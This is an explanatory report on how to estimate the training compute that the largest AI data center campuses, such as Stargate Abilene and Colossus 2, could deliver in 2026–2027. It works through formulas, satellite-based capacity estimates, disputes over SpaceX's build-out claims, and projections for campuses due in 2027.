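# How much training compute a single data center campus could deliver in 2026–2027

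## How to calculate the training compute of a campus

Developers train large AI models in data centers full of specialized chips. The biggest of these are campuses: groups of nearby buildings with AI chips under one owner or operator. The largest campuses of 2026, such as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, each have the computing capacity of about a million or more NVIDIA H100s. (The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that analysts still use as a unit of comparison.)

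A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Chips process a very large body of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The total arithmetic in the run is its training compute. More compute allows a larger model, more data, or both, so the total is a rough measure of a run's scale. Developers often don't publish it, but anyone who knows roughly how many chips a campus holds can estimate how much compute a run there could use. The calculation multiplies four numbers, and it is difficult mostly because each number has to be defined carefully.

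### Operations, rates and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together. *Estimation*, the guide the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate the compute of published models, counts this combined step as two FLOP, as chipmakers do when they report speed.

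Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse because NVIDIA writes the rate as "FLOPS" and many people write the total as "FLOPs". One teraFLOPS is 1e12 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 12 zeros), and one petaFLOPS is 1e15 FLOP/s.

A chip's peak rate is the rate it would achieve if its arithmetic units were never idle. It depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit number but takes half the space, and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, at about 1,979 teraFLOPS compared with about 989. Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that fills most 2026 sites, has the same two-to-one ratio. According to *Methodology*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, as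 far as Epoch AI knows.

Calling a run "8-bit" is a slight simplification. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that does its large matrix multiplications in 8 bits but keeps the main copy of the parameters in 32. A real run of this sort falls between the pure 8-bit and 16-bit cases.

### Utilization

No run gets the peak rate. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and when a part fails, many of them may wait for the repair. Utilization is the share of the peak that becomes useful training arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) has the usual definition, under the name model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

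$$\text{utilization} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP required per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s at the precision used}}$$

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter that the token passes through, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, when the chips work out how to adjust the parameters. Arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory doesn't count as useful, so utilization can be modest even when a chip is constantly busy.

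The same throughput is a different percentage of a chip's peak at each precision, so the calculation needs the peak and the utilization at the precision used. The system that Tao and colleagues describe reached 858 teraFLOPS of useful work per chip on B300s, which are late Blackwell chips, while training a 1.2-trillion-parameter model largely in 8-bit arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers training on the same type of chip, lists the B300's 16-bit peak as 2,250 teraFLOPS. The 858 teraFLOPS is therefore 38% of the 16-bit peak but only 19% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 38% would double the estimate.

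### The formula

With these terms in place, the calculation is short:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of a small example, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, which has a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOPS. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilization of 30%, the run comes to 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3, or 8.1e21 FLOP. Chip-days are sufficient for this calculation because 2,500 chips for one day and 25 chips for 100 days give the same total.

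The calculation multiplies all the inputs together, so if one input is off by a factor of two, the total is too.

### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), because a simple count of chips would overstate the capacity of sites with older ones. It adds up the peak 8-bit rates of all the chips at a site and divides by the peak 8-bit rate of one H100, 1.979e15 FLOP/s. A Blackwell chip of the type installed at Abilene has a peak of about 5e15 FLOP/s and counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so a campus with a million H100e may hold only 400,000 chips.

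H100e is a measure of speed, so calculating the compute of a training run also requires the run's duration, utilization, precision, and share of the campus. On a campus of one million H100e, a 30-day run using half the capacity has 15% of the compute of a 100-day run using all of it, at equal utilization and precision. The unit also leaves out memory and networking, which affect how close to its peak speed a chip can run.

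### Two sources of twofold error

Peak rates come from data sheets, and NVIDIA's usual figures are twice as high as the ones that apply to training. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit arithmetic, but specifies in a footnote that this is the speed "with sparsity" and that the speed without it is half as high. With sparsity, the chip skips half of the multiplications because a fixed pattern of the model's parameters is zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs don't use it.

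The H100 sheet can also mislead readers about H100e, because it lists 1,979 as the 16-bit speed with sparsity. H100e is defined by the 8-bit speed without sparsity, which is the same number. A reader who concludes from the sheet that H100e is a 16-bit unit will be wrong by a factor of two.

NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. That is 10 petaFLOPS per chip with sparsity and 5 without. NVIDIA lists the same 8-bit figure for the equivalent rack of B300s, and again notes that its numbers assume sparsity unless it says otherwise. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put the 16-bit speed of a chip in a GB200 rack at 2.5 petaFLOPS, which is consistent with 5 petaFLOPS at 8-bit because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast.

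The other common error is miscounting the chips. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two B200 GPUs (the AI chips) and one ordinary processor on a single board, so a rack of 72 GPUs contains 36 GB200s. But people in the industry also use "GB200" to mean a single GPU, and sometimes even use the name of the whole rack that way. Crusoe (2025), the company that built the Abilene campus, announced that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that is 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million GPUs, in a building with about 103 megawatts for its computing hardware. Each GPU would get 29 watts, far too little to run one. In Epoch AI's experience, such phrases usually refer to single GPUs, which would mean 50,000 GPUs per building. Reading them as superchips would give 100,000.

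Mistaking a count of single chips for a count of pairs, and then using the speed with sparsity, makes a campus look four times as powerful as it is.

### The reference run, worked for Abilene

This report compares campuses using a reference run, so that only the hardware differs. In the reference run, every chip on the campus works on one training run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at 40% utilization, in 8-bit arithmetic.

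Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. As of November 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 1,019,000 H100e, an estimate that rests on power figures and construction progress rather than on a published inventory. Multiplied by 1.979e15, this is a peak of 2.02e21 FLOP/s at 8 bits. The reference run is then:

$$2.02 \times 10^{21} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 7.0 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

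At 16 bits the peak rate halves, so in 100 days the campus could do about 3.5e27 FLOP, instead of 7.0e27 at the lower precision. Both totals are calculated from Epoch AI's capacity figure; neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI gives them. Epoch AI's lists of training compute count operations at both precisions equally.

The 40% utilization and the 100-day run are assumptions. The 40% looks high for 8-bit work, since *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady 21% for pretraining, the main phase of training, even measured against the lower 16-bit peak. The total is proportional to both utilization and run length, so halving either one, to 20% or 50 days, lowers the Abilene figure from 7.0e27 to 3.5e27 FLOP.

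### Checking the result

Repeating the calculation with Blackwell chips instead of H100e checks the conversion. A cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips (single GPUs, not pairs) running for three months at 40% utilization performs about 8e26 FLOP at 16 bits, based on 2.5e15 FLOP/s per chip, and about 1.6e27 FLOP at 8 bits. Abilene's capacity corresponds to roughly 403,000 such chips, which would perform 3.2e27 FLOP at 16 bits and 6.4e27 at 8 bits in the same period. Over 100 days, the totals rise to 3.5e27 and 7.0e27, which match the reference run.

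This check is weaker than it looks because the 403,000 comes from dividing Epoch AI's own total by 5e15, but it does rule out an error involving sparsity or pairs of chips. Crusoe's announcement of eight buildings with up to 50,000 chips each, or up to 400,000 in total, supports the chip count somewhat better.

An older published calculation is also consistent with this. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculated that 100,000 H100s running for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic would deliver about 6e26 FLOP. Their result can be reproduced by assuming 35% utilization, the upper end of what they reported AI labs were then getting at 8 bits. Abilene has 10.2 times the capacity of their cluster, so over the same 100 days it would deliver 6.1e27 FLOP at 35% utilization, or 7.0e27 at 40%.

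### GPT-4 as a yardstick

A figure like 7.0e27 FLOP is usually compared with the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI didn't disclose that compute, but Patel and Nishball estimate it at about 2.15e25 FLOP, on around 20,000 NVIDIA A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision. Solving the formula for utilization is a useful test. Patel and Nishball give the cluster's 16-bit peak as 6.28e18 FLOP/s, so their total implies a utilization of 40 to 44%, slightly above the value in the reference run.

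The reference run at Abilene would use about 330 times GPT-4's compute at 8 bits. GPT-4's estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, though, and at 16 bits the multiple is about 165. Abilene could in theory perform as many 16-bit operations as GPT-4's whole training run in about 14.5 hours. The increase over more recent models is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, used 4.6e26 FLOP, and the 8-bit reference run is only about 15 times that.

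In Epoch AI's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) found that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, the largest at the time, could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. This figure counts many runs side by side, so it measures the site's total capacity but doesn't show that a single run could use all of it. It dates from December 2025, and the site had grown to 769,000 H100e by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

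Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic to match GPT-4's training. At 16 bits and 40% utilization, Abilene could do about 50 GPT-4-scale runs a month in November 2026, a little over twice Lee's figure of 23 for Atlanta. At 8 bits, it could do about 100. Comparing that 8-bit figure with Lee's 16-bit figure would make the largest site's compute appear to more than quadruple in under a year, but the change in precision accounts for a factor of two.

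## How outsiders estimate the chips at a site

Outsiders mostly estimate the chips at a site, such as Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e, from its cooling equipment. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually too big to fit indoors, so it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate the power of the computing hardware, and from that the number of chips.

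### From fans to megawatts

The first step is to find the site. Epoch AI relies on company announcements, news reports and permits, but it sometimes finds sites by chance. While looking for one of Meta's sites, its researchers came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. If they know only the county, they search the images for a large building with cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that a warehouse of the same size lacks. The group estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites, which get less news coverage.

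The researchers then count the cooling units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. They convert these measurements into cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one Google building in Omaha, for example, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

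Two formulas convert cooling capacity into power:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{facility power} = \text{IT power} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the servers, network and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overhead. The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from equipment such as power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally a facility's total energy use over some period divided by the energy its computing hardware used. Epoch AI instead takes the ratio at peak capacity, which is higher because hot days require more cooling. Its default is 1.2 for the large cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

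A company that announces "one gigawatt" may mean the power for the whole facility or for the computing hardware alone. If it means the whole facility, the hardware gets about 830 MW when the ratio of facility power to computing power is 1.2, or 710 MW when it is 1.4. Either way, the figure is a capacity, and the site may draw less at any given time.

### From megawatts to chips

Dividing IT power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips:

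$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing hardware outside the AI servers. For a GB200 rack, the product of the two is 1.74, so each chip needs 1.74 times its rated power. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from records of which companies bought which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after it is sold. The chip type determines the peak rate per chip, and therefore the H100e.

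A disclosed chip count allows a more reliable calculation, which runs in the opposite direction:

$$\text{IT power} = \text{chips} \times \text{server power per chip} \times 1.14$$

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX described the first cluster at the Colossus 2 site as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power, so it multiplies the figure by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. The 110,000 chips, at 5e15 FLOP/s each, come to 278,000 H100e. This compute estimate depends only on the chip count and the data sheet, so a mistake about power wouldn't change it.

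### One building at Abilene

Both kinds of evidence are available for Abilene. Crusoe lists 103 MW of IT power and up to 50,000 chips per building. Epoch AI lists 100,800 chips for two of the buildings, or 50,400 each, which is exactly 700 racks of 72 chips and equivalent to 127,000 H100e per building. Dividing 103 MW by 50,400 chips and removing the 1.14 overhead gives 1.79 kW of server power per chip, reasonably close to the 1.91 kW that SpaceX's figures imply for the same type of chip.

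Facility power is less certain. Epoch AI's six sources, some direct reports and others outputs of its own models, give figures from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent value. If 190 MW were right and the ratio of facility to IT power stayed the same, a building could hold about 65,000 chips, but Oracle's numbers make that unlikely. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, which Epoch AI points out is 103 MW per building.

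The chip type in the later buildings is partly a guess. These buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI infers from this and the timing of chip sales that they contain B300s instead of B200s. A wrong guess would hardly matter for this report, because the two chips have the same peak 8-bit performance.

The dates on which buildings started operating are harder to establish. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, 2026, but on April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI therefore dates them to late May. For Buildings 7 and 8 there is no statement from Oracle at all. Epoch AI's researchers noticed that Building 8 in March looked roughly like Building 3 had in the previous September, allowed the same seven months for the remaining work, and arrived at early November.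 (Their own date for Building 3 is now late May, so eight months would be more consistent, and would put the last two buildings in late November.)

The estimate for a quarter of Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e depends on a comparison of two construction photos. Counting only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed would reduce the reference run from 7.0e27 to 5.2e27 FLOP.

### How far off the estimates can be

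Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that an IT power estimate in the database should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a reference run of 7.0e27 FLOP, that gives a range of 5.0e27 to 9.8e27 FLOP. Abilene's range should be narrower, given what Crusoe and Oracle have disclosed. For a site with no disclosures, a range this wide is reasonable, and uncertainty about the chip type would widen it further.

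Epoch AI reports better accuracy than this for its cooling model. The model was nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch knew the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, the predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch tuned the model on this same reference data after initially finding larger errors, so that range mostly measures how well the model fits the sites used to tune it. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can run at different operating points.

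Satellite images do not show fan speed, for example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author also worked on Epoch AI's database, gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Epoch AI's estimates of the older Colossus 1 site in Memphis, where the published capacity was 300 MW. The report also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from satellite images. This seems right for images alone. The best estimates for Abilene and Colossus 2 both depend heavily on company disclosures, which the images mainly serve to check.

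The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. They could tell that something was wrong because 1.5 GW is unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mistake that only doubled the estimate would have been harder to catch. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now puts the one operating building there at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original figure. The model can't be used for standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

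### The dispute over Colossus 2

Colossus 2 has provided the best public test of these methods, since outsiders published estimates before the company released its figures. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (*xAI's Colossus 2*, 2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site by August 22, 2025. They estimated that these could cool roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX's later filing gave the same 110,000 chips. The 200 MW estimate was below the 239 MW of IT power that the filing implies, but within the cooling model's usual error.

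On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity at 350 MW. Even on the more generous reading, that Musk meant facility power, 1 GW would include about 710 MW of IT power at the 1.4 ratio, about twice that cooling capacity.

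Tom's Hardware reported no reply from Musk or from xAI, the company that then owned the site. It mentioned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had confirmed to a user that the launch might be phased, but a chatbot's answer isn't a company statement.

The closest thing to a reply came in SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), filed after the company bought xAI in February. It reported a combined "nameplate compute draw" of 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as of March 31, defined as the number of installed chips multiplied by their all-in power draw, without cooling. So ten weeks after Musk's post, neither site alone had a gigawatt of computing hardware.

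The filing doesn't fully match the outside estimates. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 MW, which would leave about 660 MW of the filing's total for Colossus 2 at the end of March, but Epoch AI estimates only 490 MW there in early April. This may be because SpaceX counts chips once they are installed, whether or not they are running.

Epoch AI estimated that the site had 946 MW of IT power by mid-June. It based this on the chip and power figures in SpaceX's filing, including an expansion of at least 220,000 chips that the company had described as its next phase. To confirm that the expansion had happened, Epoch calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Cleanview separately estimated that satellite images from mid-May showed 59 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. At the 1.4 ratio, facility power would have passed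 1 GW between early April and mid-June, which is consistent with the forecast of May.

That forecast revised an earlier one. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of facility power in February, which was also too optimistic, by around three months. Epoch corrected the date after new images showed how much cooling was in place.

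### Compute per megawatt

Even a perfect power estimate leaves the compute uncertain, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. The table shows how much this matters. The capacities come from Epoch AI, and the last two columns are this report's calculations.

| Site and hardware | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | Reference run per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 (H100) | 100,000 | 139 MW | 720 | 4.9e27 FLOP |
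| Colossus 2, June 2026 (Blackwell) | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,180 | 8.0e27 FLOP |
| Abilene, November 2026 (Blackwell) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 | 8.5e27 FLOP |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Buildings 3–11, projected for 2028 | 3,639,000 | 1,526 MW | 2,380 | 1.6e28 FLOP |

A gigawatt of Blackwell chips has about 1.7 times the 8-bit capacity of a gigawatt of H100s, so mistaking one for the other causes a larger error than the factor of 1.4 for power. The differences within the Blackwell generation are small. SpaceX's figures imply that a B300 needs about 5% more server power than a B200, with no gain in 8-bit speed.

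The Wisconsin figure needs more caution because it comes from subtracting the site's first two buildings from the projected total, and Epoch AI doesn't name the chips it expects in the other nine. Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell, is the obvious candidate, although an even newer chip is possible by 2028. To match the projection, a rack would need about 5.4 petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity, per kilowatt of server power, compared with about 2.8 for the racks at Abilene.

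The choice of chip could matter well before 2028. Epoch AI expects a third building at Colossus 2 in early 2027 and projects that it will provide about 1,220 H100e per MW, which is typical of Blackwell chips. If SpaceX filled the building with chips as efficient as those projected for Wisconsin, it would have almost twice the compute.

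## The largest campuses and their plans for 2027

In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by power and computing capacity. The table lists the five campuses with the most capacity. The last column gives the training compute each campus could deliver in the reference run, calculated by multiplying Epoch AI's H100e figures by 6.84e21 FLOP per H100e.

| Campus | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | Reference run |
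|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.0e28 FLOP |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 7.0e27 FLOP |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 5.6e27 FLOP |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 5.3e27 FLOP |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 5.3e27 FLOP |

New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less compute. It uses Amazon's own Trainium chips and gets about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,240 at Abilene. New Carlisle was still the largest campus by power on November 6, when Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

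Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for campuses that have held the record to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates in the last three rows are therefore too close to rank reliably. Colossus 2 probably does have more compute than Abilene, since its estimate is 1.45 times as high.

### Abilene, building by building

Abilene grew in five steps. Epoch AI dates Building 1, with 127,000 H100e, to late September 2025. It dates Building 2 to December 24, based on a Texas construction filing. Buildings 3 and 4 doubled the total to 509,000 H100e in late May 2026. Buildings 5 and 6 brought it to 764,000 by September 10, and the last two brought it to 1,019,000 around November 1. The reference run grew from 8.7e26 to 7.0e27 FLOP over those 13 months.

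Over those 13 months, the chips could have performed about 9.9e27 FLOP at 40% utilization. The finished campus could match that in 143 days.

The September figure is based on Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk's statement to investors that the six delivered buildings made up 75% of total capacity. "Delivered" is slightly ambiguous, but Epoch AI assumes it means the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and not the buildings. The 75% also implies a final size of 824 MW, so Oracle's total didn't include anything beyond the eighth building.

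According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of facility power but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the expansion by partnering with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next door. Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that this site would have 740,000 H100e in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November, for a reference run of 1.0e28 FLOP. With the expansion, OpenAI would have had about 2.5 million H100e in one place and a reference run of 1.7e28 FLOP.

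Its other large US sites, in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and two more Texas counties, should be complete only in late 2028, according to Epoch AI. The first building in Shackelford County, Texas, should have about 310,000 H100e in early 2027, less than a third of Abilene's total.

### How Colossus 2 grew

The chip counts in the first three rows below come from SpaceX's stock-market filing, and the dates come from Epoch AI. The last row is Epoch AI's late November estimate.

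| Date | Chips added | Total H100e | IT power | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 1.9e27 FLOP |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 3.8e27 FLOP |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 7.6e27 FLOP |
| November 2026 | not disclosed in the filing | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1.0e28 FLOP |

(GB300 is the server version of the B300. The counts are of single GPUs.)

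The next stage includes a third building, just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) reported that Musk announced the purchase and said it would bring the company's total capacity to almost 2 GW. That total includes the older Colossus 1.

### The dispute over the next step

Musk expects much faster growth than Epoch AI does. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that 660,000 more GPUs would bring the company close to 1.44 million. According to a Chinese technology report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), Musk said that Colossus 2 was already running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. He said three batches of 220,000 GB300s each would follow, one that weekend, one at the end of November and one by the end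 of December.

That adds up to 1.21 million chips at Colossus 2, because the 1.44 million also includes 230,000 at Colossus 1. In October Musk again projected about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of the year. At 5e15 FLOP/s each, 1.21 million chips are equivalent to about 3.1 million H100e, and a reference run on them would use 2.1e28 FLOP.

The schedule called for 990,000 chips by the end of November. Epoch AI's estimate for that time corresponds to about 584,000, close to the number Musk said was running two months earlier. Some of the missing chips may be on site but not yet running. Otherwise, the campus is about 400,000 chips behind schedule.

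On December 6, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* (2026) that Musk had posted that the IT power of Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days. The article gives the current level as 1,246 MW, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Doubling it would mean about 2,490 MW in early January, enough for roughly 1.17 million chips at the present power per chip. This is almost the same as the earlier forecast, but about half of the chips would now have to start running within a month.

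Epoch AI's November 27 update projects 1,776 MW by March 2027, up from the 1,531 MW it projected for the finished site in August, when it thought even that would require some mobile coolers. At the site's present ratio of compute to power, 1,776 MW would be about 2.1 million H100e and a reference run of 1.4e28 FLOP, compared with 2.0e28 if Musk is right.

### Can SpaceX build this fast?

The strongest argument for Musk's schedule comes from SemiAnalysis. In August, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) defended his aim of adding 6 to 8 GW across all of SpaceX's sites in 2027, and possibly more than 10. By November the company's target was about 13 GW. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) considers this possible and identifies sites for more than 9 GW, with 3.6 GW already under construction.

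The evidence is mostly about construction speed. SpaceX took about five months to construct "MiniHard", a new building at Colossus 2, and is expected to take about four for another on a nearby plot in Mississippi. Colossus 2 is described as adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year, roughly twice the capacity of the Abilene campus. If the buildings are finished and the chips installed, capacity can jump when SpaceX switches on the power, so slow average growth over the previous months is a poor guide to growth in the next month.

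Still, Musk's forecast requires adding 1,246 MW in 30 days, whereas the largest increase in Epoch AI's timeline was 456 MW in the ten weeks to mid-June.

Much of the 13 GW is also irrelevant to a single-campus estimate, because it includes other sites, such as SpaceX's rocket campus at Starbase in Texas.

Electricity is the harder problem. The main supply is a gas plant in Southaven, where Mississippi has upheld an air permit for 41 turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Cleanview estimated 1.3 GW from images taken in May. The Memphis utility supplies less than 160 MW to the two Colossus campuses combined. On November 29, Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, through a 500-kilovolt link that would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power".

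The TVA hasn't confirmed this. The only approval Voltgrid News found is from August 20, when the TVA's board accepted a request for "more than 100 megawatts" from a SpaceXAI affiliate. SpaceXAI has to build the transmission lines and transformers itself, and it hasn't published a schedule.

Even counting the whole link, these sources supply about 2.5 GW. At Epoch AI's usual 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power, this would support around 1,750 MW of computing hardware, almost exactly the March projection. Musk's 2,490 MW would need about 3.5 GW at the same ratio, and would use the entire supply even if cooling took no power.

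This list of power sources is probably incomplete, because the present 1,246 MW would need about 1.7 GW at the 1.4 ratio, more than the turbines and the Memphis utility can provide together. SpaceX may have added turbines since May, or it may need less cooling than the ratio assumes, especially in winter. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX now builds so quickly that it often finds the power for a site midway through construction. By their count, it has more than 8 GW of power for over 9 GW of planned data centers.

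They also report that SpaceX is installing 5.9 GWh of batteries at Colossus 2. Batteries can smooth sudden changes in demand, but they don't generate power. A full charge would run the present hardware for less than five hours, not counting the power needed for cooling.

A doubling by early January therefore looks unlikely, but one later in 2027 is plausible if the TVA link delivers as much power as Musk says and SpaceX finds roughly another gigawatt.

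### Other campuses due in 2027

Most of the new capacity elsewhere arrives late in 2027 or in 2028. The dates and sizes below come from Epoch AI, with Colossus 2's size converted from megawatts as above. The figures for Goodnight, Hyperion and Microsoft's Abilene site date from about June 2026.

The trend column extrapolates the growth of the largest campus at any given time. Epoch AI found that this record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times per year.

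| Campus | Expected date | H100e | Reference run | Record on trend (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Buildings 1–2 | February 2027 | 889,000 | 6.1e27 FLOP | 1.9 million |
| Colossus 2 | March 2027 | about 2.1 million | 1.4e28 FLOP | 2.0 million |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 1.4e28 FLOP | 4.0 million |
| Microsoft's site at Abilene | November 2027 | 1.5 million | 1.0e28 FLOP | 4.6 million |
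| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 2,251,000 | 1.5e28 FLOP | 4.6 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.5e28 FLOP | 5.3 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, all buildings | May 2028 | 4,528,000 | 3.1e28 FLOP | 8.2 million |

Epoch AI fitted the trend to ten record-setting estimates, from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Prometheus in May 2026. With so few points, the growth rate is uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to simulate errors in its estimates, 90% of the fits gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times per year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

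The trend has held up well so far. Extended to late November 2026, it gives about 1.4 million H100e, close to the 1.475 million for Colossus 2, which wasn't used in the fit. The March projection for Colossus 2 would also be on the trend.

After that, the record should stall for most of 2027. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that no campus would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would return to the trend once QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were complete. But on October 30 it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e, according to *AI data centers updates*, its log of changes to the database. This lowered the reference run for that campus from 2.5e28 to 1.5e28 FLOP.

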